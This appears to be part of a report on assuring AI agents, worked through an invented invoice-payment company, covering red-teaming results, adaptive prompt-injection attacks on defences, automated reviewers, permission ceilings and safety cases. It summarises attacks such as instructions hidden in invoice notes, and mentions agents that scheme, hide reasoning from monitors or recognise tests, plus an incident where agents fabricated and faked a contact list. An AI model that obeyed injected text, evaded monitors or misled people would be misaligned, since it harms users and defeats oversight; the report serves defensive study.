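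If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For Opus 5 this is 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or 67%, so the attacker should have broken about 27 scenarios instead of 13. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Two older tests showed the same pattern. CAISI tried five harmful tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once each and then 25 times each. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

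| Test, without extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Success within k attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% (k = 25) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% (k = 200) | 67% |

These tests used different tasks and attackers, so the rows don't measure progress from one model to the next. They show that retrying helps an attacker a great deal, though less than the simple formula predicts, because in some scenarios every attempt fails.

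The figure that matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies cares about the success rate per attempt, while one who has chosen the invoice company and can keep writing to it cares whether any attempt will work. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the risk of detection, but this helps the invoice company only if someone is looking for them.

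An average success rate across tasks can hide how much damage each one would do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than the average, but one success would harm the user far more than any number of harmless emails.

### Known attacks and new ones

When a red team stores its attacks and runs them on every new version of an agent, the attacks become an evaluation. Testers can easily reproduce the attacks' success rate and compare it between versions. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679 successful attacks for this purpose. When rerun, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model.

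Such a rate depends on which attacks are on the list, and a list with many attacks developed against weak models will make a strong model look more robust than it is. Only 44 of the stored attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

A fixed list of attacks also becomes outdated as developers learn to block what is on it. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government red-teamers then developed new attacks on the model using one set of office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging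 environments that they weren't designed for.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to 12 published defences for language models. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add warnings or reminders to the model's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a standard list of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Of the four defences that use a separate program to screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

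Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers large computing resources and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Anthropic reasonably objects that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and can't practise on it at length. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence should not depend on its attacker lacking resources or knowledge, which has long been the standard assumption in computer security. Full knowledge wasn't always necessary either. Attacks beat one defence, which relied on a hidden check, 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with it. Anthropic's objection is also weaker for the invoice company if its agent is a standard product, because a fraudster can buy the same product and practise in private without alerting the company.

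### Finding, fixing and verifying

Red-teaming makes an agent safer only if someone repairs the faults and checks the repairs. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, went through this cycle with Anthropic in a two-week pilot on the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the reviewer would block them. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and threats related to AI safety. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the team also used existing benchmarks and a dynamic test in which the attacks did not come from the agent's own behaviour.

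Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then hardened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the hardened reviewer with a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. If Apollo had reused only the attacks it had shared, Anthropic could have achieved a perfect result by blocking exactly those.

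On the second set, the hardened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Suppose the set contained 1,000 attacks, of which the old version missed 120. The hardened version would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 of the other 880. Total misses would fall from 120 to about 78, a miss rate of 7.8%. Anthropic reported a similar fall for both sets together, from 12% to 7%.

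The 18 new misses show why testers should rerun the attacks that failed before as well as those that succeeded. Testers should also rerun ordinary actions to see whether the reviewer now blocks more of them. Anthropic did not report how the repair affected ordinary work. It cautioned that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo had designed the attacks to expose the reviewer's weaknesses.

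The pilot also raised questions that any company with an approval gate has to settle, including when to intervene. The invoice company could stop the agent when it changes a supplier's bank details, which would block some harmless corrections, or wait until it sends a payment, which leaves only one chance to catch the fraud. Apollo found that a reviewer must also determine what the user authorised and where information may safely go. A reviewer needs enough context to judge this, but every additional document takes time and money to read and may contain a prompt injection.

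### Whether a repair works on new attacks

The Apollo result seems to conflict with *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues found that three defences that trained models on collections of attacks did not protect them from new ones. One of them let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test but 96% of the adaptive attacks. The Apollo repair, by contrast, worked against about half of the attacks that the old reviewer had missed and Anthropic had not seen.

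Part of the explanation is that the two tests measured different things. Apollo's second set of attacks came from the same team and exercise as the first, and the published comparison ran both versions of the reviewer on the same attacks. It shows that the repair works on similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks against the finished defence, as a determined criminal would. Nobody has published an equivalent search against the hardened reviewer, so its miss rate against such a criminal could be much higher than 7%.

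The kind of repair probably matters too. A reviewer that doesn't know whether a repository is public will misjudge many different attacks, and supplying that fact helps with all of them. The invoice company has a similar choice. It could train a filter on the red team's emails, which would mostly stop emails that resemble them. Or it could make the payment software refuse any account that is not in the supplier register, however persuasive the email. The red team would then have to attack the register, where the company can concentrate its checks. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted material from directing them, instead of relying on training alone.

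Training can still help if developers generate new attacks as it proceeds. Nasr and colleagues note that this has made image-recognition models meaningfully robust, but only against the types of attack used in training.

### What 720 failed attacks show

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack several coding agents with prompt injections. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the automated reviewer was on.

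If the 720 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/720, or 0.4%. But if each scenario either always works or never works against a given agent, the nine repetitions add no information. The test then contains only 72 observations, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. In the other tests of repeated attacks, successes were concentrated in particular scenarios, so a cautious company should plan with the 4% figure.

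Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the agents in the results faced attacks designed for a different model. An attacker who refined attacks against Opus 5 and its reviewer might succeed more often. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own connection to the web browser, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser products.

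The result is also weak evidence about the reviewer. With no reviewer and no other added safeguards, the latest Claude models let through only 0.09% of attacks on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. A reviewer's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

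Anthropic published these results on 7 August 2026. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on Claude Code's automated reviewer that worked 80% of the time, and added a reader's correction that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. The test's 0.4% and 4% bounds did not cover this attack, because Trajectory Labs had tested only prompt injections. A company that reads "no successful attacks" in a report should therefore check which kinds of attack the testers tried.

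### Who should attack

When Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers in 2025, people still found attacks that the automated methods missed. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours people, because it sets one search method against the combined efforts of more than 500 competition participants. Automated attackers have since become stronger, and they are much easier to rerun after every change. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 used an automated attacker for coding and attacks by professional red-teamers for web browsing.

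Large competitions are useful partly because they attract a few exceptional attackers. In 2026, one participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hires three testers could easily miss someone like that. But competitors on a public platform don't know the invoice company's suppliers, or which excuse its finance manager would believe for a late change of bank details. Its accounts staff do, so the company could pair them with an outside specialist in language models.

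Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers first try to break their own defences by hand, since they know those defences best, and then make it easy for others to try. Human testers should receive full details of the defences so that they don't use up their budget discovering what an insider or a patient criminal could learn anyway. Outsiders reading the results will also want to know how independent the attackers were of the developer.

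The attackers' findings need careful handling because a list of working attacks is useful to criminals. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes.

### When to stop

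Participants in the 2026 competition never reached a point where they stopped finding successful attacks. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some of those successes reused the same idea, so a red team that wants to measure its progress should count distinct weaknesses. Even if that count levels off, the agent may still have weaknesses that the team has not thought to look for.

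The invoice company will therefore have to set a testing budget, which should reflect how much an attacker could gain and would spend. A fraudster hoping for $40,000 might find several weeks of work worthwhile, so one afternoon of testing would be far too little. An afternoon might be enough if an attack could only make the agent file an invoice in the wrong folder.

Sometimes the company should stop the exercise early. If the red team gets a payment through by three unrelated routes on the first morning, finding a fourth would teach the company little. Its engineers should remove the agent's ability to pay new accounts and then ask the team to start again.

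Red-teaming also has to resume after it stops, because the agent and its attackers both change. Apollo Research plans to repeat its campaigns when a developer releases a new version of a reviewer or when the models that the reviewer supervises become riskier. The invoice company could likewise repeat its campaign when it gives the agent a new model, tool or permission. Between campaigns, it could include the stored attacks in its nightly tests, which would detect repairs that had stopped working but would not find new vulnerabilities.

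## Running the four tools as one programme

When the invoice company adds its red team's emails to the nightly tests, red-teaming supplies material for evaluation. Each of the four tools can supply material for the others in this way. A company that gives each tool to a different department, with its own reports and deadlines, can easily miss most of the benefit.

### What passes between the tools

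If the company's provenance records include a hash of the agent's configuration with every test result, the company can check whether the agent in use today is the one that passed. Reviewers can use the records to see, for example, that an account number first appeared in yesterday's email. The records also help the red team, which needs a list of everything the agent reads that an outsider can write.

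Evaluation helps the company decide how much the agent may do alone. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 routine invoices but gets 12 of 200 foreign-currency invoices wrong. (These and all later figures for the invoice company are invented.) The company can let the agent prepare routine payments while a person handles foreign-currency invoices.

A successful attack should lead to both a permanent test and a rule. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill, and an attacker has hidden instructions in a note on the invoice. In one run, the assistant selected the attacker's payee instead of the supplier. The invoice company could add similar notes to its nightly tests and adopt the case's underlying rule that text in an invoice never counts as permission to change who gets paid.

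Reviewers' decisions can become tests too. When the finance manager corrects a draft, the record contains the invoice, the agent's mistake and the right answer. Near misses, such as a draft payment to a wrong account that the payment software refused, are just as useful but easier to forget because nobody lost money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends feeding findings from live monitoring back into tests. The company should be more careful with approvals than with corrections, because a tired reviewer who approves a wrong payment would put a wrong answer into the test set. It could use only approvals that a second person has checked.

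### Limits that good results cannot raise

The programme starts with the October claim that at most one payment in 10,000 goes to an unverified account. The company narrows the claim further by excluding foreign-currency invoices, because a person now prepares those payments.

Next, the company sets permissions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate the permissions an agent has today from a ceiling that its own performance can never raise. In their model,

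active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling,

where ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. The invoice company's ceiling might allow drafts of up to $50,000 to accounts already in the supplier register, with only drafts up to $5,000 active at first. Good results could raise the active limit towards $50,000. They could never let the agent edit the register, which would take a new decision by the finance director.

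Zhang and Zhang want a fixed ceiling because an agent helps produce its own track record, and competent work doesn't show that the agent would resist an attack. They prove that the agent's actions stay under the ceiling if every consequential action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that correctly judges the action's effects. They haven't measured how well the scheme works in practice.

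One of IMDA's case studies describes the limits on a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

### Earning more autonomy

How much a company should let an agent do depends on more than the agent's ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume, and divides this autonomy into five levels. At the first, the agent performs a task only when a person calls it. At the third, it carries out several steps under supervision, and at the fifth it holds delegated authority within set policies. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at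 the lowest three levels.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives rules for moving an agent between levels of autonomy, separately for each skill. An agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up through the later levels, it must need fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, its correction rate must be below a set limit, and a person must authorise the promotion. It moves down automatically when quality falls. Making promotion harder than demotion makes sense for payments, since a late demotion can lose the payment itself, while a late promotion takes up staff time.

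A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. They recommend periodic planted checks, which also let a company adjust the rate for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers correct 0.6% of the invoice agent's drafts but find only three of 20 planted errors, the true error rate is closer to 0.6% ÷ 0.15, or 4%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%, and the calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Even so, the agent would clearly not be ready for promotion, despite its low correction rate.

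Dayos, a business software company in another of IMDA's case studies, set its agent's autonomy by type of task. It scored each kind of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo the mistake and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

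There is little evidence yet that such ladders prevent harm. The Dayos case reports money saved but no error rates. Weber and Taneja's pilot used another model to judge the quality of an agent's output, and didn't test the promotion rules. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar four-stage progression and illustrates it with an email agent, but doesn't test it either.

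### Which 800 payments to review

Suppose the finance staff can carefully examine 800 payments a month, which takes 133 hours at ten minutes each. The company can therefore escalate at most 8% of its 10,000 payments. If the staff's attention runs out as Turan's fatigue model assumes, escalating more could let more fraud through.

Reviewing the 800 largest payments would be simple but wasteful. A better ranking multiplies the chance that a payment is wrong by its amount and by the share the company could not recover:

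| Payment (invented figures) | Chance it is wrong | Amount | Share lost for good | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old supplier, usual account | 0.01% | $60,000 | 50% | $3 |
| Old supplier, new account | 1% | $3,000 | 90% | $27 |
| New supplier, transfer the bank cannot recall | 0.5% | $20,000 | 100% | $100 |

The $3,000 payment deserves more attention than the $60,000 one. The company can only guess at the probabilities, but the smaller payment still deserves more attention unless the chance of error on the new account is below about 0.11%, a ninth of the company's guess.

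The company might spend 200 reviews on first payments after a change of bank details, 150 on first payments to new suppliers, 250 on other payments over $25,000, and 100 on transfers that the bank can't recall. Another 80 could go to a random sample of the rest, which may reveal problems the rules didn't anticipate, and 20 to planted errors. If more payments qualify in a busy month, the extra ones should wait. The finance manager could clear the queue by raising the $25,000 limit or spending three minutes on each payment, but either would undo the reasoning behind the 800 reviews.

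### Changing a supplier's bank details

A false entry in the supplier register can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a stricter arrangement for such high-risk actions, based on how institutions govern professionals. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate authority. In the same way, the agent can plan however it likes but has no power to carry out the high-risk action itself. For a change of bank details, this would work as follows:

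1. The agent declares that it wants to change a supplier's account to one ending in 9920. A control program, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls the hub, issues a random identifier for the request and lists the confirmations it needs.
2. The agent collects them. The callback system confirms that an employee phoned the supplier on a number already in the register. The bank confirms that the account holder's name matches. The approval system confirms that the finance manager agreed. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
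3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that no confirmation is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts and refuses the change unless every condition holds.
4. If the rule allows the change, the hub edits the register itself or gives the agent a permission that covers only this edit. It adds the decision to a hash-chained log.

The agent can't forge a confirmation because it doesn't have the sources' keys. It can't reuse February's phone call either, because that confirmation carries a different identifier. A fraudster gains little by convincing the agent, because the agent's opinion doesn't count as evidence. But a shared identifier doesn't guarantee that every source checked the same account, so the company should include the account number in each answer and have the hub compare the numbers. The payment software can also require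 the hub's signed receipt before it first pays a new account.

At 200 changes a month and ten minutes per call, the phone calls alone would take about 33 hours a month. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the burden may be out of proportion for routine actions. The model is a proof of concept, so there is no evidence yet on how much fraud it would stop.

### When a source is wrong

A signature proves who confirmed a fact, but the fact may still be false. Suppose a fraudster gets the supplier's phone number in the register changed in December, then asks in March for the supplier's bank details to be changed. The employee phones that number and unknowingly reaches the fraudster, and the callback system signs the false confirmation. The bank's check passes because the fraudster opened an account in a similar name, and the finance manager approves the change because both checks passed. The hub then applies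 its rule correctly and changes the bank details.

The company could have taken the phone number from the original contract, so that one altered register entry could not corrupt the check. It could also have delayed the first payment by two days and written to the supplier's old address. It had also made an earlier mistake by not classifying changes of phone number as high-risk, because Salfeld-Nebgen's model protects only the actions that the company classifies that way.

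Once someone discovers the fraud, provenance records show which other changes relied on the callback system. At 200 a month, there would be about 600 since December. The company should hold payments to those accounts, cancel the callback system's key and verify the accounts another way, starting with the largest payments due. Once the key is cancelled, the hub rejects all new changes of bank details, which inconveniences honest suppliers but stops the losses.

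A correct confirmation can also go out of date, for example if a supplier reports a stolen mailbox an hour after the phone call. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and a second check just before the change reduces it further. The hub also has no way to check whether a valid request serves the company's interests, so an agent could still do harm through a series of individually legitimate steps.

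### Assembling the safety case

Before releasing the agent, someone has to judge whether all this evidence is enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm here means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

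The argument allots half of this allowance to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own. It assigns every harmful scenario to exactly one cause, so the shares add up. Barrett and colleagues also list 18 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. One is that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 target. Much of the evidence didn't exist yet, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on its controls.

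The invoice company could make a simpler argument. A payment can reach an unverified account only if the software pays an account outside the register or the register contains an account that nobody properly verified. The first two rows below cover these routes, the third covers errors that reach reviewers, and the fourth covers keeping the evidence relevant to the agent in use.

| Claim | Evidence (invented) | What would defeat it | Owner |
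|---|---|---|---|
| The payment software refuses accounts outside the register | It refused 500 of 500 bad test payments, and every transfer on the bank statement appears in its log | A transfer that reached the bank by another route | Head of IT |
| Every new account in the register has all its confirmations | The hub's log and a red-team report | A source that confirmed a false account | Register manager |
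| Reviewers catch most false changes they see | They found 18 of 20 planted errors | Fewer than 15 found in any month | Finance director |
| The agent in use is the one that passed | Matching configuration hashes | A provider that changes a model without renaming it | Agent's product manager |

The 500 refusals support the first claim only if every transfer passes through the payment software, so the company also needs the bank statement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that a real safety case by Google DeepMind lacked this kind of reasoning and attached evidence directly to claims. The safety case's top claim still referred to "AI model X in deployment Y", although the evidence covered particular models. Barrett and colleagues add that nothing the agent wrote should count as evidence until someone has independently established it.

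### Limited release and retesting

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It built further controls before expanding access. The invoice company could begin in October with 500 payments a month to 40 long-standing suppliers, capped at $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. It would decide in advance how to respond to alerts. A draft to an unregistered account might stop the agent at once, while slow order matching could wait until morning.

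By January the agent handles all 10,000 payments. In February the provider releases a new version of the model. The configuration hash no longer matches, so the harness limits the agent to drafts that a person must send. Under the same rule in RobotCorp's case, an updated agent can propose code but not merge it until it passes its tests again. The invoice company reruns 3,000 routine invoices, 600 with new bank details, and the red team's stored attacks. The old version made no mistakes on the 600, but the new one makes nine. With 200 such invoices a month, that would mean about three bad drafts a month. The finance director restores the agent's permissions for routine invoices and has people prepare the others.

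Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old approval unsafe to rely on:

| What changes | Example at the invoice company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model | Drafts only, until the agent passes its tests again |
| Tools or access | The agent gains access to a second database | Review its permissions and test the new tool |
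| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to read attachments | Give the helper narrower permissions and test the two together |
| Stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them | Require a separate approval for sending |
| Trusted material | The agent begins storing suppliers' emails in its memory | Record their source and review them before large payments |
| Safeguards | An update changes the approval gate | Stop payments until someone has tested the gate |

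An old approval can also become unsafe even if the agent hasn't changed. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a company had lowered its threshold for procurement review of invoices to $25,000. Nobody updated the agent's written procedure, so the agent skipped the review for a $45,000 invoice. A database field also showed that this supplier required a review, but the procedure did not tell the agent to check that field.

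Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. Sound tests of a trading agent in calm markets may reveal little about how it would behave in a crash. When the tests no longer apply, Shajari's system reduces the agent's authority and gives the new limits a new version number. If a trade was approved under version 41 and is still waiting when version 42 takes effect, the software rejects it at the last moment and requires a new approval. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that it prevents losses in practice. The invoice company should similarly cancel Monday's unused approvals if it tightens the payment limit on Tuesday.

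### An incident and a withdrawal

In April the company loses $27,000 to a new supplier, which sent small, genuine invoices for two months and then split a false bill into three invoices of $9,000, each below the $25,000 limit. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) calls these tactics warm-up fraud and structuring, and notes that both are familiar from card payments. In the benchmark's tests, a widely used scanner for attacks on language models detected the planted manipulation but not the payment evasion.

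Nobody hijacked the agent, and the supplier's account was verified. The October claim still held even though the company lost money, because it covered payments to the wrong account but not payments on false bills. The company stops automatic payments to suppliers less than six months old and uses the action record to find similar patterns. It also limits each supplier's total over 30 days, turns the three invoices into a permanent test and asks the red team to try to get around the new limit. The finance director adds a claim about false bills to the safety case, with its own evidence.

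The following year, the company replaces the agent with another product. It cancels the agent's credentials, unused approvals and scheduled payments, and keeps the records in case of later disputes. In RobotCorp's case, the agent's code needs to be audited in robots that customers have already bought. The invoice company should likewise check the payments that the agent prepared but nobody sent. It also needs staff who can match invoices by hand until the new product is ready.

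### Who decides

Each decision needs a named owner, or people will assume someone else has made it. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm in IMDA's collection, divides responsibility for a report-writing agent among four parties. The owner of the use case answers for its responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the developers manage changes to the model, and the staff who use the drafts check and approve them.

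At the invoice company, the finance director would set the claim, accept the remaining risk and sign the release. The head of IT would grant permissions and maintain the stop mechanism. The product manager would run the tests, and the security team would lead the attacks. The security team shouldn't report to the product manager, because its findings could delay the product manager's launch. Anyone in the finance department should be able to stop the agent, but only the finance director should be able to restart it.

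The provider decides when to replace a model, so the company needs a contract that guarantees notice. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also supply safety cases their customers can build on. RobotCorp could make little use of Google DeepMind's safety case because it relied on oversight inside Google and covered only severe harm. Outside reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion.

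### The paperwork objection

A sceptical manager might say that all this produces documents rather than safety. Barrett and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write documents that merely look coherent. For example, a language model could fill in every row of the invoice company's table in a minute.

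Barrett and colleagues propose testing the decision-maker as a remedy. Before signing, that person should be able to explain the case, reason about it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. For example, the finance director could predict how long the agent would take to stop after an alarm, and the company could then trigger an alarm to check. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but did not run them, though they found that the preparation forced their own team to admit gaps in its understanding.

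Another fair objection is that the checks take staff time. If preparing a payment by hand takes five minutes, the agent saves about 833 hours a month, and the reviews and phone calls take up 166 of them. That may be worthwhile for payments but would be clearly excessive for an agent that books meeting rooms.

A month without a loss is weak evidence that the programme works. Even if bad payments averaged two a month, twice the rate the claim allows, about 14% of months would have none. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as a low correction rate.

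Measurements are more informative when the company already knows the right answer. It can count how many planted errors reviewers find, time a practice shutdown, and check what share of live payments came from a version that had passed its tests. It can also measure how many days pass between a successful attack and a repair that withstands a new attack. Finally, it can count how often the evidence changed a decision, for example by delaying a release, removing a permission or adding a rule. In the invented year above, the agent lost one of its tasks after the February tests, and the April fraud led to a new limit. If a company's records contain no similar changes after several model updates, the sceptical manager is probably right.

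## Which kinds of failure each tool can catch

The false bill in the April fraud was split into three and passed every check the invoice company had. A different kind of failure would have tested different checks, so the company needs to know which tool it relies on to catch each kind.

IMDA sorts agent failures by outcome: wrong actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption of connected systems. This helps a company estimate the damage, but it is less useful for choosing a safeguard. A payment to the wrong account may come from a misread digit or from a fraudster's hidden instruction, and these causes need different safeguards. The table below therefore sorts failures by cause.

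### The coverage table

"Prevent" means the tool can stop the harm before it happens, either directly or by revealing a weakness that the company fixes in time. "Detect" means it can reveal the failure early enough to limit the damage. "Explain" means it helps only afterwards. The entries are judgements about typical cases and assume a single company that runs all four tools well.

| Failure | Provenance tracking | Human oversight | Evaluation | Red-teaming |
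|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake | Explain | Prevent | Prevent | None |
| Hijacking through material the agent reads | Detect, if software checks where text came from | Prevent, if the reviewer has independent evidence | Prevent, for known attacks | Prevent |
| A compromised tool or supplier | Prevent, if someone altered the tool after signing | None | Detect | Prevent |
| An action beyond the agent's authority | Prevent, if software checks authority at the moment of action | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
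| Gradual drift | Detect | None | Detect | None |
| An authorised action with a harmful result | Explain | Prevent, if the action reaches a reviewer | None | Prevent |
| A failure arising between agents | Explain | Detect | Prevent, if the company tests the agents together | Prevent, if the red team attacks them together |
| An agent that pursues its own aim while appearing to comply | Explain | None | None | Prevent, by testing the limits around the agent |

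Provenance tracking prevents harm only through signatures and credentials, which software can check before an agent acts. The record of an agent's actions can at best reveal a problem in time for someone to stop it.

### The entries most open to dispute

A plain log would only help explain a hijacking afterward. Software can also label each piece of text with its origin and keep the label attached as the text moves through the system. This is called taint tracing. If the invoice agent takes an account number from an email, the number reaches the payment software with the label "outside email", and the software can hold the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend the technique for tracing an attack from agent to agent, while IMDA recommends it at the planning stage, to map where untrusted material could travel. The labels are hard to keep precise because anything a model writes after reading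 an email may reflect that email.

A reviewer can stop a hijacked agent only with evidence that the agent did not supply, such as the supplier register. People can also screen the agent's inputs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's collection of cases, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this step as the agent improves. Screening by hand would be far too slow for 10,000 invoices a month, and it wouldn't catch text that an attacker has hidden from human readers.

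Suppose the invoice agent uses a currency-conversion program, and an attacker changes it to overstate every amount by 2%. If the attacker altered the program after its publisher signed it, the signature no longer matches and the harness can refuse to run it. If the attacker broke into the publisher's systems and signed the altered version there, the signature is valid, and the company's records can only help it find the affected payments. The finance manager would probably miss the error, because the approval screen shows the converter's figures. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, requires a trust check when a user first connects an outside tool server, but a tool can pass that check and become harmful later. Nightly tests on invoices with known exchange rates would reveal the overstatement.

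An accurate record of an agent's authority doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A check at the moment of purchase would have prevented this.

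An agent can also exceed its authority by asking another agent to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The invoice agent can't edit the supplier register, but if it can message an agent that has permission to, the second agent may treat its request as an order. The register software should therefore check whether the person or agent that started the request had authority to make it.

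Reviewers see one payment at a time, so they can't easily notice drift. If the agent used to query 5% of invoices and now queries 3%, someone has to compare months to see the change. A red-team campaign lasts only a few weeks, so it is also likely to miss drift. Rerunning its stored attacks can reveal drift, but that counts as evaluation.

Evaluation gets "none" for authorised actions because evaluators can test an agent only for harms that someone has thought of. The company's new test for split invoices would catch a repeat of the April fraud, but nobody had written it in March. A red team might have found the weakness if the company had asked it to cause a loss without breaking any rule.

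The "detect" under human oversight needs qualifying for failures between agents, because noticing a failure may not be enough to stop it. In mid-2025, several companies' models were organising an event together in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. While looking for it, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that made it look like the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days. People noticed the problem and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search ended only when a person stepped in. A record of who had created the file, and from what, would have shown that it was worthless.

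The last row is the hardest to defend. Reid and colleagues point out that tests can't rule out an ability that an agent is trying to hide. They are writing about other organisations' agents, but a company has the same problem with its own agent if that agent may be hiding something, especially if it can recognise a test. Reviewers also have little evidence to work with, since by definition the agent's visible behaviour looks acceptable.

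Red-teaming can still help because it doesn't have to establish the agent's goals. In containment testing, people play the part of the agent's model and try to get past the agent's restrictions. If they find a way to pay an unregistered account, the company can block that route. This testing doesn't catch harm the agent could do within its restrictions.

Reid and colleagues consider an agent's written reasoning one of the best available signs of misalignment, although it doesn't always reflect the agent's actual reasoning. They advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of training, because a model rewarded for a clean report may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

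### Useful and wasteful overlap

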